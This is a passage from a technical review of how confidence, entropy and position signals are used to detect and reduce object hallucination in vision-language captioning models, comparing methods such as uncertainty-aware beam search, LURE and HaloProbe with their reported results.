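The separation has a practical advantage, though. If a new instruction makes the model describe small objects first, $g$ will be wrong, but it has only two inputs, so retraining it should take far fewer labeled captions than retraining $f$. This works only if the decoding signals keep their meaning under the new instruction. With a single classifier, there is no obvious way to replace just the part that learned the old order.

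Users of commercial models usually can't see attention, but they can still combine an object's position in the caption and its number of mentions with whatever token probabilities the provider returns. *HaloProbe*'s results without attention suggest that such a detector would reach an AUROC of around 83% on ordinary LLaVA-1.5 captions, with most of that performance coming from position and mention count. Mentions can't be fully counted until the caption is finished, and the count doesn't help with a one-sentence caption that names each object once.

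## Can a captioning system use these scores to remove hallucinated objects?

Captioning systems that act on confidence or entropy hallucinate less, but they also tend to leave out real objects. In the systems with the best results, confidence is one signal among several and probably a minor one.

A low hallucination rate can mean only that the captions contain little detail, so a more informative measure is how many real objects a method removes for each hallucinated one. If 5% of a model's objects are hallucinated, deleting objects at random would remove 19 real ones for every hallucinated one. The earlier estimates for LLaVA-1.5-7B imply that deleting every object above an NLL threshold would remove only about 0.7 to 1.5 real ones for each hallucinated one. But cutting words out of a finished caption can make its sentences ungrammatical, so researchers have mostly built the scores into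 the way a system writes, chooses or revises its captions.

### Penalizing uncertainty during beam search

Xiao and Wang changed beam search so that it prefers captions the model is sure about. Their version, uncertainty-aware beam search, subtracts a penalty from each candidate's total log probability and keeps the candidates with the highest value of

$$\log p(y \mid x) - \lambda\, u(y \mid x)$$

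where $x$ is the image, $y$ is the caption so far, $u$ is the combined uncertainty of its tokens, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose one candidate puts a vase on a table and has a log probability of −6.0 and an uncertainty of 0.15. Another leaves out the table and has −7.0 and 0.05. Ordinary beam search picks the first. With $\lambda = 20$, the totals become −9.0 and −8.0, and the second wins.

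They tried penalizing epistemic uncertainty (disagreement between separately trained copies of the model), aleatoric uncertainty (the copies' average entropy) and the sum of the two. The results are for BUTD, one of their four small captioning models. The last column is calculated from the object counts and hallucination rates.

| Penalty | Weight | Objects mentioned | Hallucinated | Generic captions | Real objects lost per hallucinated one removed |
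|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7,328 | 5.5% | 0% | – |
| Epistemic | 20 | 7,078 | 4.9% | 0.2% | 3 |
| Epistemic | 40 | 6,912 | 4.2% | 1.5% | 3 |
| Epistemic | 80 | 6,493 | 3.6% | 4.6% | 4 |
| Aleatoric | 1.0 | 6,800 | 4.7% | 1.0% | 5 |
| Aleatoric | 4.0 | 4,349 | 4.1% | 28.4% | 12 |

The heaviest epistemic penalty removed about 170 hallucinated objects and 670 real ones. Random deletion would have removed 17 real objects for each hallucinated one, so the penalty does pick out errors, but four fifths of the objects it removed were real. The penalized captions still mentioned more objects than the human reference captions, which had 6,114.

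Under the heaviest aleatoric penalty, more than a quarter of the captions were generic sentences such as "there is no image here to provide a caption for". Stock sentences keep entropy low because each word is easy to predict from the ones before it. Epistemic uncertainty is a better target for the penalty because it stays low even when "couch" and "sofa" are both likely, as long as the copies of the model give each word similar probabilities.

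The penalty also applies to every word in the caption, including words that don't name objects. In one of Xiao and Wang's examples, a weight of 20 removed the hallucinated table under a vase from the caption and added that the flowers were white. In another, a weight of 80 changed the description of a wooden cutting board topped with food to "a cutting board that has a bunch on it". CIDEr, which measures how closely captions match human ones, fell for all four models as the weight increased.

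The bigger obstacle today is that the epistemic penalty requires an ensemble, which in these experiments meant five copies of each model. A single large vision-language model can use only the aleatoric penalty, which gave the worse trade-off.

### Rejecting captions that contain a doubtful object

Petryk and colleagues left beam search alone and used confidence to choose among its results. OFA, their captioning model, produced 25 candidate captions per image. Starting with the most probable, the system checked the confidence of every COCO object in the caption and rejected the caption if any object fell below a threshold. It returned the first caption that passed, and a caption with no COCO objects passed automatically. If all 25 failed, it went back to the original first choice. (It could have declined to give a caption, but that would have made the methods harder to compare.)

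The algebraic version of the method takes confidence directly from the model's token probabilities. The learned version adds a small network, which Petryk and colleagues trained on human captions that the captioning model hadn't seen. They gave the model the beginning of a human caption, such as "a dog", and had it predict the next word. They labelled the prediction correct if a human caption with the same beginning continued that way. These labels are noisy because they can mark a suitable word as wrong. If people wrote "sleeping", "asleep" and "laying", the method correctly labels "standing" as wrong, but it also labels "resting" as wrong. The network's advantage over the model's own probabilities is that it also uses the words that come after the one it scores.

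They set the threshold on validation images so that at least 99% of the accepted objects were real. About 98% of OFA's objects were real to begin with, so this is less strict than it sounds. The results for the largest OFA model were:

| Method | Captions with a hallucination | CHAIRi | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original first choice | 2.79% | 1.78% | 144.4 |
| Algebraic confidence | 1.81% | 1.24% | 140.7 |
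| Learned confidence | 1.74% | 1.17% | 141.8 |
| Re-ranking by an image-text matching score | 2.57% | 1.76% | 126.5 |
| First choice of a model trained on the extra captions | 2.20% | 1.38% | 153.3 |

The learned version needs extra human captions, so as a control (last row), Petryk and colleagues trained the captioning model on those captions instead. That alone achieved more than half of the learned version's improvement and raised CIDEr by 9 points. The algebraic version beat the control without training a new network. On the smallest OFA model, the algebraic version only reduced the share of captions containing a hallucination from 11.0% to 9.9%, and the learned version reduced it to 8.8%.

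Most of the captions the system replaced had no hallucinated objects. The learned version changed the caption for 5,401 of 20,252 images. Among these, the share with a hallucination fell from 6.78% to 2.81%, or from about 366 captions to 152. The system replaced about 25 captions for every one it fixed.

Dividing the per-caption hallucination rate by CHAIRi gives a rough number of objects per caption, assuming each flawed caption contains one hallucinated object. The result is 1.57 for the original captions, 1.46 with algebraic confidence and 1.49 with learned confidence. On this estimate, both versions mention 5% to 7% fewer objects and lose roughly 7 to 10 real objects for each hallucinated one they remove. Random deletion would lose 55, because hallucinations are rare here. Some of this loss is harmless. In one image the system replaced "apples" with "fruit", which is reasonable when the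 picture is unclear, but COCO has no class for fruit, so the word isn't counted as an object.

I doubt that rejecting whole captions would work for the long descriptions that current models write.

 

If each real object has a 95% chance of passing the threshold, a correct caption passes 90% of the time with two objects but only 54% of the time with twelve. Long captions therefore need a method that changes only the doubtful part.

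### Rewriting the doubtful parts

LURE, the program by Zhou and colleagues, does this with a second vision-language model, called the revisor. It works in three steps:

1. A vision-language model describes the image, and LURE records the NLL and position of each object.
2. LURE replaces objects with a high NLL, and objects near the end, with a placeholder that stands for "I don't know".
3. The revisor looks at the image and the masked caption and writes a new caption, in which it can fill each gap with a better word or drop it.

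To train the revisor, Zhou and colleagues started with 5,000 images and correct descriptions. They had GPT-3.5 add objects that often occur in similar scenes and objects that a captioning model had been uncertain about. They then masked uncertain objects and objects mentioned late in the description, and fine-tuned MiniGPT-4 to recover the correct description. The fine-tuning took about 10 minutes on a single GPU.

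The revisor reduced hallucination in captions from all six models they tested:

| Model | Captions with a hallucination, before → after | CHAIRi, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 26.8% → 19.7% | 7.3% → 4.9% |
| LLaVA | 54.0% → 27.1% | 11.3% → 6.4% |
| MMGPT | 56.6% → 22.2% | 11.0% → 5.6% |
| LLaMA-Adapter | 58.8% → 35.3% | 13.7% → 9.1% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 71.2% → 18.8% | 16.5% → 5.4% |
| InstructBLIP | 40.0% → 21.0% | 8.2% → 5.1% |

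The improvement also holds outside COCO and without CHAIR's labels. People who checked captions of 200 ImageNet photographs by hand found hallucinations in 24% of LLaVA's captions, down from 58%.

How much of this comes from confidence? Zhou and colleagues removed one factor at a time, both in training and in use, and tested the revisor on MiniGPT-4's captions:

| Version | Captions with a hallucination | CHAIRi |
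|---|---|---|
| Original captions | 26.8% | 7.3% |
| Revisor without co-occurrence | 22.6% | 4.9% |
| Revisor without position | 22.3% | 5.8% |
| Revisor without NLL | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| Full revisor | 19.7% | 4.9% |

Without NLL, the revisor still achieved about four fifths of the reduction in flawed captions. Position mattered more than NLL on both measures, which is consistent with its better record as a detector. The differences are one to three points and have no error bars, so the order could change in another run. Fine-tuning MiniGPT-4 on the revisor's data raised the share of flawed captions to 31.0%, so the extra data alone doesn't explain the improvement.

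Zhou and colleagues also checked whether the revised captions had become less useful. They report that, on average, the revisor removed 56% of hallucinated objects and only 1.6% of correct ones, while captions became 1% to 16% shorter. These removal rates don't fit their CHAIR results. Of every 100 objects in LLaVA's original captions, 11.3 were hallucinated. Removing 56.5% of those and 2.15% of the real ones, the figures they give for LLaVA, would leave a CHAIRi of 5.4%, but they measured 6.4%. The revisor would have had to remove about 19% of the real objects to produce that rate. For mPLUG-Owl, the measured rate is lower than the removal figures imply, so the two analyses probably count objects differently, and the true loss of real objects remains uncertain.

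### Choosing or editing captions with a trained detector

*HaloProbe* uses its detector, which combines attention, confidence, position and repetition, in two ways. One is a form of beam search. The model samples five continuations of 20 tokens each, and the detector labels every object in them as hallucinated or real. Each continuation then gets the score

$$S = n_{\text{hal}} + p_{\text{hal}} - \beta\,(n_{\text{corr}} + p_{\text{corr}})$$

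where $n_{\text{hal}}$ and $n_{\text{corr}}$ are the numbers of objects with each label, and $p_{\text{hal}}$ and $p_{\text{corr}}$ add up the detector's confidence in those labels. The continuation with the lowest score becomes part of the caption, and the process repeats until the caption is finished.

The setting $\beta$ determines how much weight real objects get relative to hallucinated ones. *HaloProbe* sets it to 0.1, so one hallucinated object cancels out ten real ones. Suppose the detector is 90% confident in all its labels. A continuation with three real objects and one hallucinated one scores 1.33, while one with just two real objects scores −0.38. The lower score wins, so the system picks the second. If neither continuation contains a hallucination, the one with more real objects wins, so this score favors further description, unlike a pure penalty on uncertainty.

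The other use is to edit a finished caption. *HaloProbe* marks each flagged object with a dollar sign, then instructs GPT-5 to delete the marked objects, fix the grammar and add nothing new. This edit doesn't require the image.

The table compares both with two methods that change attention inside the model. PAI strengthens attention to the image, and DIML shifts attention toward image regions that many attention heads focus on. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of the image's objects that the caption mentions. The captions come from LLaVA-1.5-7B.

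| Decoding | Method | Captions with a hallucination | CHAIRi | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | None | 51.6% | 15.2% | 75.1% |
| Greedy | PAI | 34.5% | 9.1% | 76.0% |
| Greedy | DIML | 25.0% | 6.7% | 76.1% |
| Greedy | Detector and GPT-5 edit | 17.6% | 5.2% | 75.2% |
| Beam search | None | 52.0% | 15.6% | 74.6% |
| Beam search | PAI | 33.5% | 9.4% | 75.8% |
| Beam search | Detector picks continuations | 25.2% | 7.2% | 76.1% |

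Editing gives the lowest hallucination rates with almost no change in F1, but it loses some correct detail, since recall must fall if precision rises and F1 stays the same. Taking precision as 100% minus CHAIRi, recall drops from about 67% to 62% with editing and to 64% when the detector picks continuations. Editing would then lose 0.6 real objects for each hallucinated one it removes, though this is approximate because CHAIRi counts repeated mentions. In one example, LLaVA described three laptops on a kitchen counter along with keyboards, a mouse, a bowl, a cup and a bottle. The edited caption mentions only the counter and the laptops.

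*HaloProbe* argues that changing a model's attention also damages its writing. In 500 captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B, an attention intervention raised the share of redundant word pairs from 9.4% to 15.4% and the average length of the longest repeated passage from 3.2 to 7.0 tokens. One caption repeated "rice pilaf" over and over. CHAIR doesn't penalize this repetition. Selecting or editing captions generated without changing attention avoids the problem, but requires generating five continuations at every stage or calling a second language model.

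The method also works on newer models, according to CHAIR. With greedy decoding and editing, the share of captions with a hallucination fell from 24.8% to 12.2% for Qwen3-VL and from 31.6% to 16.6% for InternVL3.5. But CHAIR supplied the labels for both training the detector and testing the captions. According to Wang and Lai's audit, most of CHAIR's hallucination labels for Qwen3-VL-8B are wrong, so some of this improvement may come from deleting objects that are in the photograph.

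These results provide little evidence about confidence itself. Removing it barely affected the detector's AUROC, and none of the captioning experiments left out confidence alone. Position and repetition clearly matter. Without them, 37.4% of the edited greedy captions contained a hallucination, compared with 17.6% for the full detector. Without the detailed attention inputs, the figure was 20.0%, which looks surprisingly good for a much weaker detector. That detector may have deleted more real objects, which these rates don't measure.

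### Intervening when entropy is high

Some recent methods use entropy to decide when to intervene while the model is writing. In *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Alvi, Shuvo and colleagues (2026) build on a technique called steering. They measure the average difference between the model's internal state when it answers a question with the image and its state when the image is masked. Adding this difference to the internal state during captioning pushes the model to rely more on the image. They add it only when a risk score exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The score is high when the current state points away from the direction of the difference.

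Their contribution is to lower the threshold when the model is uncertain:

$$\tau_{\text{eff}} = \tau - w\,\hat e\,|\tau|$$

Here $w$ is a weight and $\hat e$ is the previous token's entropy, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Their settings for LLaVA-1.5-7B are $\tau = -0.094$ and $w = 0.5$, so the threshold drops to −0.141 when $\hat e$ reaches 1. About 72% of caption tokens have high enough entropy for that, so in practice the gate mostly switches between two thresholds. Because the gate uses the previous token's entropy, the threshold for "bench" in "sitting on a bench" depends on the model's uncertainty about "a".

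| Method | Tokens with steering | Captions with a hallucination | CHAIRi |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0% | 53.0% | 15.3% |
| Fixed threshold | 21% | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Lower fixed threshold | 58% | 30.5% | 14.0% |
| Threshold depends on entropy | 58% | 29.0% | 13.6% |

The method in the third row serves as a control because it steers as often as the entropy version. Compared with this control, entropy accounts for only 1.5 of the 24 points by which the share of flawed captions fell. Alvi and colleagues call this margin modest and give no confidence intervals. Steering and the entropy calculation together add only about 2% to the time per token.

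The captions probably also name fewer objects. The share of captions with a hallucination fell by 45%, but CHAIRi, the share of named objects that are hallucinated, fell by only 11%. If the captions named as many objects as before, nearly as many hallucinations would have to be concentrated in about half as many captions. Average length also dropped, from 96.1 to 87.6 words. Alvi and colleagues leave measuring coverage to future work. With the GPT-5 edits, by contrast, both rates fell by about two thirds.

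A captioning system can reduce hallucinations without losing detail. *Self-Correcting Decoding with Generative Feedback for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports lower CHAIR rates, higher recall and longer captions than regular decoding, in captions of up to 64 tokens. However, its method makes corrections using generative feedback, not a confidence threshold.

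*See Only When Needed* (Lei, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses entropy to decide when the model should give more attention to the image. In the model's later layers, the method calculates a provisional entropy for the next token. If this is above a threshold, the next layer gives more attention to image patches that resemble the current text token. With captions of up to 128 tokens, this reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5 captions with a hallucination from 56.6% to 43.6%, and the model took only 3% longer per token. Adding contrastive decoding, which penalizes words that the model would also predict without the image, reduced the share to 39.6% but took 47% longer than regular decoding. On InstructBLIP, even the full method reduced the share only from 54.2% to 52.8%.

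PAI's attention change, which is applied whether or not entropy is high, reached only 54.8% on LLaVA-1.5 without contrastive decoding. This favors intervening only when entropy is high, but the two methods also direct attention to different parts of the image, so the difference can't be attributed to entropy alone. The main CHAIR comparison also omits recall and caption length, so it doesn't show how much detail the captions lost.

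Lei and colleagues show a case where their method fails. The model described a plane that wasn't in the photograph, but entropy stayed below the threshold in layer after layer, so the intervention never started. They regard this as an inherent limit of methods that rely on uncertainty, and suggest contrastive decoding as a safeguard.

Systems outside captioning use similar triggers. *Thinking in Uncertainty* (2026) changes how a multimodal reasoning model decodes and adds visual guidance when token entropy is high. *SAVOR* (2026) trains a model to give a calibrated confidence for its whole answer. If the confidence is low, the model answers again using an enlarged part of the image, and it abstains if confidence in the second answer is also low. The model still returns a wrong first answer if its confidence is high.
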